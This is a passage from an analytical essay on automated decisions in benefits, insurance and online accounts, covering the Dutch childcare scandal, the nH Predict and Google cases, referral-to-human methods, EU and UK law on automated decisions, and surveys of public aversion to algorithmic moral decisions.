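The Dutch law had no general hardship clause. The Council of State, the government's legal adviser, recommended one when the bill was drafted in 2004, but the cabinet refused. The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented injustice", the report of a parliamentary inquiry) reports that the cabinet argued the office had so many allowances to pay that it would have to process them mechanically, and exceptions would disrupt this.

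Six years before the risk model came into use, the government had asked human officials to apply the rules to the letter, and they did. Critics of automation who say a person would have shown mercy need to explain why so few officials in this office could.

The law was also less strict than officials claimed. The relevant article said that a parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery", which could mean either the amount overpaid or everything the parent had received. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed, and the highest administrative court upheld all-or-nothing recovery for years. On 23 October 2019 the same court reversed its position and applied the principle of proportionality, although parliament had not amended the article. The inquiry concluded that the law had never required such harshness, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the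 tax authority.

Appeals failed for different reasons in Australia and the Netherlands. In Australia, the tribunal members read the law correctly, but the department ignored them. Dutch parents could appeal to the highest level, but the judges there agreed with the authority. A right to a human decision does little for a claimant if everyone who reviews the case misreads the rule in the same way.

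A civil servant at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that recovering the full amount was a severe punishment for parents who did not know they had done anything wrong. In 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whom the authority had treated too harshly. The authority's chief legal adviser wrote an internal memo about the problems that same year, but parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020.

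The government apologised and resigned in January 2021. By then parliament had passed a wider hardship scheme, and in December 2020 the cabinet had promised a lump sum of €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Officials were still assessing some parents' claims in 2025. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the report of a second inquiry, by the Tweede Kamer, examined how the affair could have happened. The inquiry's chair, van Nispen (2024), presented the findings and blamed political choices made when the law was written: the missing hardship clause, the unclear article, and a system that made parents carry the financial risk of their estimates.

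### How long an elderly patient may stay

The disputes over American health insurers are harder to judge, because the evidence comes mostly from lawsuits and journalists, and the companies contest it. About half the members of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65, get their cover through private insurers, in plans known as Medicare Advantage. These plans often pay for a nursing home stay after hospital treatment, and the insurer decides when to stop paying.

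naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used a program called nH Predict to help with these cases. The program compares a new patient with records of about six million past patients and estimates how long the patient will need care.

In November 2023 the families of two men who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. One of the men, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after less than three weeks of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care over the following year. The lawsuit alleges that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors' judgement and knew it was usually wrong.

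UnitedHealth answers that nH Predict is a guide that helps staff and families plan care, and that it does not make coverage decisions. The company says it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Both accounts could be partly true. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents and former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. If that is right, a person made each decision but had almost no freedom in it. The managers would have turned an estimate of how long patients like Lokken usually stay into a limit on how long he could stay. The fault would be in their target, and a more accurate program would not fix it, because half of all patients need longer than the median.

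The lawsuit's most quoted figure is a 90% error rate for the tool, which is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. But according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 1,000 denials, that would mean two appeals and about two reversals, with the other 998 decisions left unchecked. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably well below 90%, though nobody outside the company can say how far below.

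Appeals follow a similar pattern across the whole industry. The health research organisation KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against fewer than 12% of these denials, but won over 80% of those appeals. An insurer can lose most appeals and still save money if few people appeal. An appeal that takes months is little help to a frail patient who has to pay the nursing home in the meantime.

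In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the breach of contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that clinical staff would make the decisions. The judge also excused the families from completing Medicare's lengthy appeals process first. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

### Medicare's trial and the clinician's signature

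The traditional, government-run part of Medicare used to require advance approval for very few treatments. In January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR, due to run for six years, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and one type of knee surgery. A qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse a request.

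Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, though it has said it will also judge them on the quality of their decisions. The arrangement still resembles Köbis and colleagues' experiment, in which most people who could turn a machine's dial towards profit did so without telling it to cheat. Nobody has to instruct the software to refuse doubtful requests if the companies earn more when it does.

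Several states have passed laws to stop health insurers from leaving refusals to AI. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse treatment as not medically necessary. Texas and Arizona have since passed laws with a similar aim. These laws would not have helped Gene Lokken, because states have little power over Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules do require those plans to consider each patient's circumstances and not to rely on an algorithm alone.

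A clinician's signature may not mean that the clinician has reviewed the claim. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a system that compared diagnoses with approved treatments. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and several former Cigna doctors said they had signed off denials in batches without opening the files. Cigna replied that the system was a simple way to speed up payment for routine tests and did not stop anyone getting treatment, since the patients had already had the tests.

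### A photo taken for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photos before a video appointment, so he took some on his phone, and a doctor prescribed antibiotics. The phone automatically copied the photos to his Google account. Two days later Google disabled the account for what it called a severe violation of its policies, and reported him. Kashmir Hill reported the story in The New York Times in August 2022, identifying him only as Mark.

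Google looks for images of child abuse in two ways. One compares each picture with a list of known illegal images, and rarely makes mistakes. The other, which it introduced in 2018, uses AI to recognise abuse in pictures that aren't on the list. This can uncover victims the police don't yet know about, but it also flags pictures like Mark's.

The AI was right about what the picture contained, but nothing available to it showed that a nurse had asked for the picture. This makes it a case of missing facts, like the student with no credit history. A human reviewer at Google also looked at the picture before the company reported it, but had no more background information than the AI did.

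Mark appealed, explaining the infection, but Google turned him down. He had lost his email, his contacts, the photos of his son's early years and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number. The police obtained a warrant for the contents of his account, and an investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Because Mark's phone and email no longer worked, the investigator told him by post.

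Mark appealed again, with the police report as evidence, but Google still refused to restore the account. The company told the Times that it stood by its decision. Hill found that almost the same thing had happened to a father in Houston.

The scanning mistake was understandable, and a successful appeal could have made it harmless. But the appeal failed, even though Google's staff by then had better evidence than any algorithm could have given them. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material when they find it, but it does not require them to keep anyone as a customer. So although the police could clear Mark of a crime, only Google could give him back his email. In the table of questions about authority, his case would be one where he could contest the decision but nobody was willing to overrule it.

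Google disabled over 270,000 accounts for child sexual abuse material in 2021. If 99.9% of those decisions were right, about 270 innocent people lost their accounts that year. A company of Google's size could afford to have someone read the police reports in 270 cases.

### A hiring test that did better than managers

These cases all became scandals, and inquiries seldom examine systems that work well. Economists have studied some of the successes. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-paid service jobs, such as data entry and call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red based on their answers. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

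The companies introduced the test at different times and places, so the researchers could compare similar hires made with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, in work that many people leave within months.

The researchers then looked at how often managers passed over a green applicant to hire a yellow one. People hired by managers who made more of these exceptions left sooner. If the managers had been noticing things the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer, so the result suggests that the exceptions came mainly from bias or poor judgement. In the invented benefit office, officials' exceptions also caused more mistakes than they corrected.

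Staying in a job is only one measure of a good hire. A test can reduce turnover and still be unfair to some group of applicants, much as the Dutch risk model could find real errors and still discriminate. The test also gave the applicants whom managers rejected no new way to appeal.

The companies could tell that the test was better because they knew how long everyone stayed. A benefit office could make a similar comparison, but only on questions of fact, by checking whether payslips supported the officials who had overruled the software.

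## Law and design: sending doubtful cases to a person

A benefit office can give its software a third option besides paying or stopping a claim, which is to refer it to a person. Referral falls between letting software decide every claim and letting officials overrule it whenever they like. It answers the objection that a binary decision procedure forces every case into a yes or a no, but critics can still ask whether the software refers the right cases and whether the person who receives them decides any better.

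### When a referral is worth its cost

Engineers have studied referral since the 1950s, when C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets out Chow's 1970 rule, which compares the penalty for a mistake with the penalty for asking a person.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of *d*, which is less than a half. If the software has confidence *p* that its answer is right, deciding the claim itself has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. It should therefore refer the claim whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, that is, whenever *p* is below 1 − *d*. If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the software decides the claims on which it is at least 80% confident and refers the rest.

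This version treats all errors as equally bad, but wrongly stopping the cleaner's benefit could make her lose her home, while wrongly paying it costs the office £300. Suppose a wrongful stop counts as a loss of 10, a wrongful payment as 1 and a referral as 0.5. If *q* is the probability that the payment should stop, the expected loss is *q* from paying and 10 × (1 − *q*) from stopping. The software should then pay when *q* is below 50%, stop when it is above 95%, and refer everything in between.

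According to *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), engineers still lack practical guidance on where to set these two cut-offs. Part of the problem is moral, since whoever sets the benefit policy must decide how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful stop.

Now suppose the office receives 10,000 claims. The software decides 9,000 of them with 98% accuracy and the other 1,000, on which it has low confidence, with 65% accuracy. It makes 180 errors on the clear claims and 350 on the doubtful ones. The total then depends on what happens to the doubtful claims:

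| Who decides the 1,000 doubtful claims | Errors on them | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 350 | 530 |
| Reviewers who err on 20% | 200 | 380 |
| The same reviewers, if they approve half the software's answers unread | 275 | 455 |
| Reviewers who approve whatever the software proposes | 350 | 530 |

Reviewers who get one claim in five wrong still prevent 150 errors. That is 0.15 errors for each claim they read, so a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 15% of what an error costs. If the reviewers got more than 35% of the doubtful claims wrong, the office would do better to leave those claims to the software.

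Chow's rule also requires the software's confidence to be calibrated, so that it is right on 80% of the claims it is 80% confident about. Charoenphakdee and colleagues warn that these probabilities can be hard to estimate, especially with neural networks. Their method only works out whether the confidence is above or below the cut-off.

### Teaching software to defer

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that a program can be unreliable because a claim is ambiguous or because it is of a new kind. A claim is ambiguous if similar records have turned out differently. Two claimants may both show £1,800 in March, one because her wages came late and the other because she took a second job. A payslip would help to tell them apart, but thousands more records of the same kind would not.

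When a claim is new, meaning unlike anything in the training data, the program may give a wrong answer with high confidence. Engineers therefore often add a separate filter that compares each claim with past ones before the program processes it.

The office can set a confidence cut-off after buying the software, and change it later. It can also use a model trained to give "I don't know" as one of its answers. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes these mechanisms and notes that an organisation can combine them, sending a case to a person if the model answers "I don't know" or if its confidence in any other answer is below the cut-off.

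A more ambitious method, learning to defer, takes account of how good the reviewer is. Engineers give the program an extra output, "defer", and train it on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and an official's answer. The program gets credit for choosing the correct answer, or for choosing "defer" when the official was right. It learns to defer the cases in which the official is more likely than the program to be right. If the program is 65% likely to be right about a claim, it defers to an official who is 80% likely to be right, but decides the claim itself, despite its low confidence, if the official is only 60% likely to be right.

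Most such systems assume that the official is equally good all day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks a reviewer's recent record and sends fewer cases to someone whose accuracy is falling. It beat the standard method in their tests, though the reviewers in those tests were simulated. (An office might prefer to give a tired official a break.)

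All these methods need a correct answer to learn from. The office can find one for a question of fact, such as whether wages were late. When mercy conflicts with equal treatment, it could use the majority view of a panel of senior officials as the "correct" answer, but the program would then learn to send cases to whichever official agrees with the panel.

Referral also affects some groups more than others. Programs' predictions tend to be least certain for people who are under-represented in the training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that referring uncertain cases can widen the gap in accuracy between groups. People in the groups referred more often may also wait longer. If the software refers 5% of British-born claimants and 30% of recent immigrants, a much larger share of the immigrants will wait weeks for an official while their rent is due.

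### Confidence and moral doubt

Suppose 97 out of 100 officials stopped the payment in past cases like the cleaner's. A well-calibrated program trained on their decisions will recommend stopping hers with 97% confidence, so it won't refer her case to a person. It has correctly predicted what officials do, but its confidence isn't evidence that they were right.

The legal scholar Courtney Cox uses the term "normative uncertainty" for doubt about what one ought to do. In her example, a self-driving car might predict almost exactly how badly it would injure each person in its path, but its owner could still be unsure which way it should turn. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) distinguishes this doubt from disagreement, because a person deciding alone can also have it.

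Some moral doubt shows up in a model's behaviour. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the same everyday disputes several times. The disputes that produced varying verdicts were also those in which rewording the story most often changed the verdict. On average, any two of their four models agreed on only about 71% of disputes. So an office could put each claim to several models, several times, and refer it to a person if the answers differ.

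That would still miss cases in which the models are consistently too sure. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested how models check factual claims against evidence. Besides "supports" and "refutes", the models could answer that the evidence conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims labelled in the dataset as having conflicting evidence, four recent models picked a side between 21% and 48% of the time, although they had been told not to and given three examples of the right answer.

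One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%, so the claim would not have gone to a person under any sensible confidence cut-off.

When Xu asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side. This suggests asking "is there a serious case on both sides?" as a separate question, though none of the remedies Xu tried removed the problem. The disputes were also about facts rather than moral questions, and nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels.

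*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that did not contain enough information to settle the answer. The models often made an arbitrary assumption, such as alphabetical order, and adding an explicit "uncertain" option stopped this only in some settings. In Dickerson and colleagues' kidney experiments, models hardly ever used the options for indecision.

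The official who receives a referred case may be just as unsure what is right, but she can weigh how serious each possible mistake would be. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that equal treatment should take priority and 40% likely that mercy should. If mercy should, stopping the payment is a serious wrong, which she scores at 10. If equal treatment should, paying is a minor wrong, which she scores at 2. The expected wrong is 4 if she stops the payment (40% of 10) and 1.2 if she pays (60% of 2), so she pays, even though she thinks equal treatment should probably take priority. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes this kind of weighing as one influential approach to moral uncertainty.

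A program built to apply the more probable principle would stop the payment. Cox objects to systems whose designers "just pick" an objective in this way, because this ignores the stakes. A designer could instead program the system to weigh the stakes too, but would have to decide how a wrong on one moral view compares with a wrong on another, and there is no agreed way to do that.

Cox also thinks such reasoning weakens the argument that people should decide because they can explain their decisions. In her letter to the cleaner, the official would probably defend mercy, and would not mention that she thought equal treatment was more likely to be right.

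Low confidence is therefore a useful reason to refer a case to a person, but it cannot be the only one. An office can also refer all cases of a certain type, such as those that might lead to eviction or those in which the claimant asks for a person.

### Legal routes to a person

A hardship clause lets officials depart from a rule when applying it would be unduly harsh in a particular case. German tax offices, for example, may waive a tax if collecting it would be unfair in the circumstances. Sending hardship cases to officials largely answers the Dutch cabinet's objection that exceptions would disrupt the processing of childcare benefits, because a computer can keep making the ordinary payments while officials handle the exceptions.

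Since 2017 German law has also controlled which official decisions a computer may make alone. Under the general law on administrative procedure, an authority may fully automate a decision only if legislation allows it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. Tax offices may assess returns entirely by computer, but an official looks at any return where the taxpayer has written something in the free-text box. Officials must also check a random sample of returns.

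The general rule would not have protected the cleaner, because the fault was in the monthly income limit itself, which seems to leave no room for judgement. The free-text box might have helped her, since she could have written, "February's wages came late," whether or not the software detected a problem.

The best-known right to human review is in Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. The article generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

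Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its reach depends on how courts read that word. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by sending its score to another firm that relies heavily on it.

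In February 2025 the court ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she had a right to an explanation of how the check had used her data to reach that result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

National courts have examined whether human reviewers played a meaningful part in decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

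In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), a compromise text from April 2026 keeps the prohibition but would make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would give lenders more freedom to automate than a strict reading of "necessary" does now.

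On 21 October, EU member states agreed their position on the changes to data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed theirs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two sides pass an amendment.

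Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems, including those that decide who is eligible for public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to check each decision.

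These duties will not apply to systems such as benefit software until 2 December 2027, or to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The EU set these dates in the AI part of the simplification package, which it adopted on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

The Platform Work Directive gives additional protection to people who work through apps such as Uber by requiring a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) points out in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that the directive relies on ideas from the GDPR, so weakening the GDPR could make these rights harder to use.

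Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make significant decisions entirely by software on most legal grounds. The law treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. Organisations must tell the people affected, and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A claimant like the cleaner could still ask for an official to intervene, but perhaps only after the software had stopped her money.

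Some lawyers doubt that people need a right to a human decision. Aziz Huq has argued for a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead, since people are also biased and often just as hard to understand. Cox replies that this is little comfort when nobody is sure what a better decision would be. Her reply works for grey-area cases, but when a debt has been wrongly calculated, we know what a better decision is. A claimant would then reasonably prefer the person or machine that makes fewer mistakes.

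### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Many reviewers, even experts, defer to the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. A hospital that relied on these radiologists to catch the AI's errors would miss more than half of those errors.

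Some reviewers overrule the machine more often for one group than for another. Alex Albright's 2019 study, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, looked at bail in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could override the default to correct the score's mistakes. Among defendants with moderate scores, they overrode it more often for black defendants than for similar white ones, which increased racial inequality.

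A selective override can also be a moral judgement that the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines the use of risk scores in Virginia sentencing. Young defendants had high scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges regularly gave them lighter sentences than the scores suggested. The judges were following a long tradition of treating young people as less to blame. Counting "errors" by reoffending would misjudge these decisions, because it treats preventing crime as the only aim of sentencing.

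Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen results when the AI alone did better. This supports sending people only the cases they handle better, as learning to defer tries to do, rather than asking them to approve everything.

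Telling a reviewer only that the machine was unsure can backfire. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. They may have taken the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing much was wrong.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He concluded from the earlier evidence that they relied on people to do things that people generally cannot do. He also thinks these policies can make matters worse, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system and shifts blame for failures from the people who chose the software to front-line staff.

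The best evidence against complete pessimism about human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate with the help of a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

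A later study of the same county, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues in 2022, compared the workers' decisions with those the county would have made by following the score alone. The score alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9%. This was the opposite of the effect in Kentucky, where human discretion had widened a racial gap.

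The Allegheny workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard or read the caller's account, which the score did not include, they could look up the family's records themselves, and they made this kind of decision every day. Green's conclusion seems right for reviewers who see little more than a recommendation, but it is too strong for those with independent information about the case.

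### What makes a review real

Reviewers need "time, information, incentives, and cognitive engagement" to contest a machine's answer, according to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno. At 24 seconds each, one official could review the 1,000 doubtful claims in under seven hours, but would have no time to phone an employer. At 20 minutes each, the claims would take about 333 hours. If the longer reviews prevented 150 errors, preventing each one would take a little over two hours of an official's time, which seems worthwhile if an error can lead to an eviction.

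The reviewer must have information the software did not have, such as the claimant's own account. She should also be given a reason for the referral that is specific enough for her to know what to look for, such as "the payslip is missing" rather than "low confidence". *Unequal Uncertainty* considers a design in which the reviewer of an uncertain case never sees the software's prediction, so she cannot defer to it. Given Jabbour's results, an office should test that design before relying on it.

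Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that when nobody answers for an AI's decision, it is because of how people designed the software and the institution around it. They want clear lines of human accountability, and staff who can verify that the system is working properly. They also point out that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and that this correction is lost if a single system takes over. An office could preserve some of it by having two officials judge the hardest cases separately, then discuss any on which they disagree.

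A reviewer also needs the power to change the result in time to help. If the reviewer can only recommend that another department reconsider, the cleaner may lose her flat before that department responds. Google's staff had the power to restore a father's account after the police cleared him, but did not, so the office also needs someone to check cases where a reviewer refuses to overrule the original decision.

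Reviewers also need protection from blame, because they get into more trouble for wrongly overruling the software than for wrongly agreeing with it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in such a job a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system she has little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An office can protect its reviewers by checking their approvals as strictly as their overrides, and by not punishing overrides that were reasonable on the evidence they had.

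The office can then test whether its reviewers are correcting errors. To reduce 350 errors to 200, they must change at least 150 of the software's answers, so if they change only 30 out of 1,000, they are not achieving the improvement in the example. Even many changes would be weak evidence that the reviews work, since some changes may be wrong. A better test is to mix in some claims with recommendations the office knows are wrong and count how many of these errors the reviewers catch.

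## Surveys: what people say they will accept

The public might dislike a benefit office's use of AI even if the office gave its human reviewers time, information and real power. Psychologists study this dislike as algorithm aversion, the preference for a human decision-maker over a machine that decides as well or better. Their findings are relevant to whether the public will revolt, but not to whether the office's power is legitimate.

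Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, which are short invented stories. Suppose 400 people read about the cleaner whose February wages arrived in March. Half of them, chosen at random, read that an official stops her payment, and the other half read that a computer does. Everyone rates the decision from 1 to 5. If the average is 3.4 for the official and 2.6 for the computer, the computer is almost certainly the reason for the gap, since nothing else in the story differs. But the 2.6 does not measure how many people would tolerate such software in their own town. The rating depends on how the story is written and what readers imagine the computer to be like, and readers lose nothing by objecting.

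### Parole boards, surgeons and drones

The finding that people dislike machines making moral decisions goes back mainly to *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018). The paper reports nine studies in which participants from the United States and Canada rated how acceptable it was for a person or a machine to make a decision. The table shows average ratings out of 5 from five of the experiments, each comparing two groups of a little over 100 people. The effect size, *d*, is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

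| Decision | Human | Machine | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| A drone strike that kills four children | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Risky surgery on a boy, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

People objected to the machine even when its decision turned out well. They rated a machine that saved the boy about as low as a doctor whose decision killed him, although the two studies described the doctor slightly differently.

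Bigman and Gray propose that people object to machines making moral decisions because they think such decisions need a mind that can both think and feel. In the parole study, participants rated the computer somewhat below the human board for thinking and planning (2.73 against 3.88) and far below it for feeling (1.20 against 3.70). In most of the studies, both kinds of rating helped explain why participants found machine decisions less acceptable than human ones. This evidence is limited because people who already object to a machine may rate its mind lower as a result.

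A more direct test gave the explanation little support. Some participants heard the medical computer describe its emotions in an expressive voice, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. Participants rated the expressive computer higher for feeling, but its acceptability was 2.43 against 2.29 for the flat one, a difference that could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unnerves people, and that this cancelled out the benefit.

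People were more willing to accept the machine as an adviser. When 100 people chose who should decide about the boy's surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice.

Accuracy also mattered, but only when participants could compare the doctor with the computer. If both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. If the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. The other 28% showed clear algorithm aversion, preferring a doctor with a 25% failure rate to a computer with a 5% failure rate. Yet when separate groups rated only the doctor or only the computer, a higher success rate made no reliable difference. A news story about one bad decision by a machine is more like the separate ratings, because readers seldom see the human error rate for comparison.

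### The same advice from a person and an AI

People do not always welcome advice from an AI either. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group hiding in a cellar. An adviser, described as either a human expert or an AI, then recommended an answer. The recommendation and the principle behind it were the same under either description.

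People trusted AI advisers less than human advisers, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and would put more blame on someone who followed their advice. The standardised effects were fairly small, at 0.12 for trust and 0.25 for willingness to trust them on other issues. Participants also distrusted both human and AI advisers who recommended killing one person as a means of saving others, and across the studies they expected AI to give that kind of advice.

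Even people who agreed with the AI's advice thought they were less likely to agree with the AI next time than with a human adviser. Myers and Everett suggest that people may regard good advice from an AI as a fluke. This suspicion has some basis, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models often change their verdict when the same story is retold in the third person.

The aversion seems to be partly a reaction to the AI label. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications written by people or by language models and guessed which were which. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Overall, they agreed about equally with both. They agreed more with the models in "personal" moral scenarios, roughly those in which someone harms another person directly, and more with people in non-moral scenarios. These results are of little help to a benefit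 office that has to tell claimants when software made the decision, because the disclosure itself may provoke the aversion.

### Turning off life support

Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues ran eight experiments with 5,837 people for *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, a study led from the University of Turku in Finland. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man called Andy has been in a coma for five years and will probably never wake up. Either a doctor or an AI decides whether to turn off his life support.

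People approved less of turning off the machine keeping Andy alive when the AI decided than when the doctor did, both in an English-speaking sample of 628 and in a Czech sample of 301. For the decision to keep him alive, they rated the doctor and the AI about the same. This difference between the two decisions was modest, explaining about 2% of the variation in approval in the English-speaking sample. According to AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*, participants generally preferred turning the machine off, so they rated the AI lower for the decision they themselves favoured.

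This is a problem for Bigman and Gray's explanation. If people object to machines because machines lack minds, they should also object when a machine keeps Andy alive. Laakasuo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment about a patient who refuses medication. People approved equally of a human nurse whether or not the nurse forced the patient to take it, but they tolerated a robot nurse only if it respected the refusal.

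The gap between doctor and AI also disappeared when the patient was awake and asked to die. Perhaps people accept a machine that follows the patient's wishes or leaves things as they are, but not one that ends a life on its own judgement. That would fit all these results, but it is an after-the-fact guess. Laakasuo and colleagues say that none of their hypotheses held consistently and that readers should treat the work as exploratory. They did find that people thought the AI less competent and less able to explain itself, which accounted for part of the gap.

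Making the AI an adviser did not remove the gap, although most of Bigman and Gray's participants had wanted the doctor to have a computer's advice. But Bigman and Gray asked people to choose in advance how a decision should be made, while Laakasuo and colleagues asked their participants to judge a decision to let a man die. A hospital's patients might like the idea of AI advice in general but object once it has contributed to a death.

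### Where people accept a machine

In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied a more limited role for AI, checking that a company follows moral rules set by someone else. In one experiment, 259 people read about a shoe company that had appointed either an executive or an AI to check for unethical practices in its factories. Those told the AI would do this were slightly more willing to buy the shoes (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7, *d* = 0.26). The AI's advantage was similar for milk and T-shirts among 396 Australian students, and larger for a bank (*d* = 0.73).

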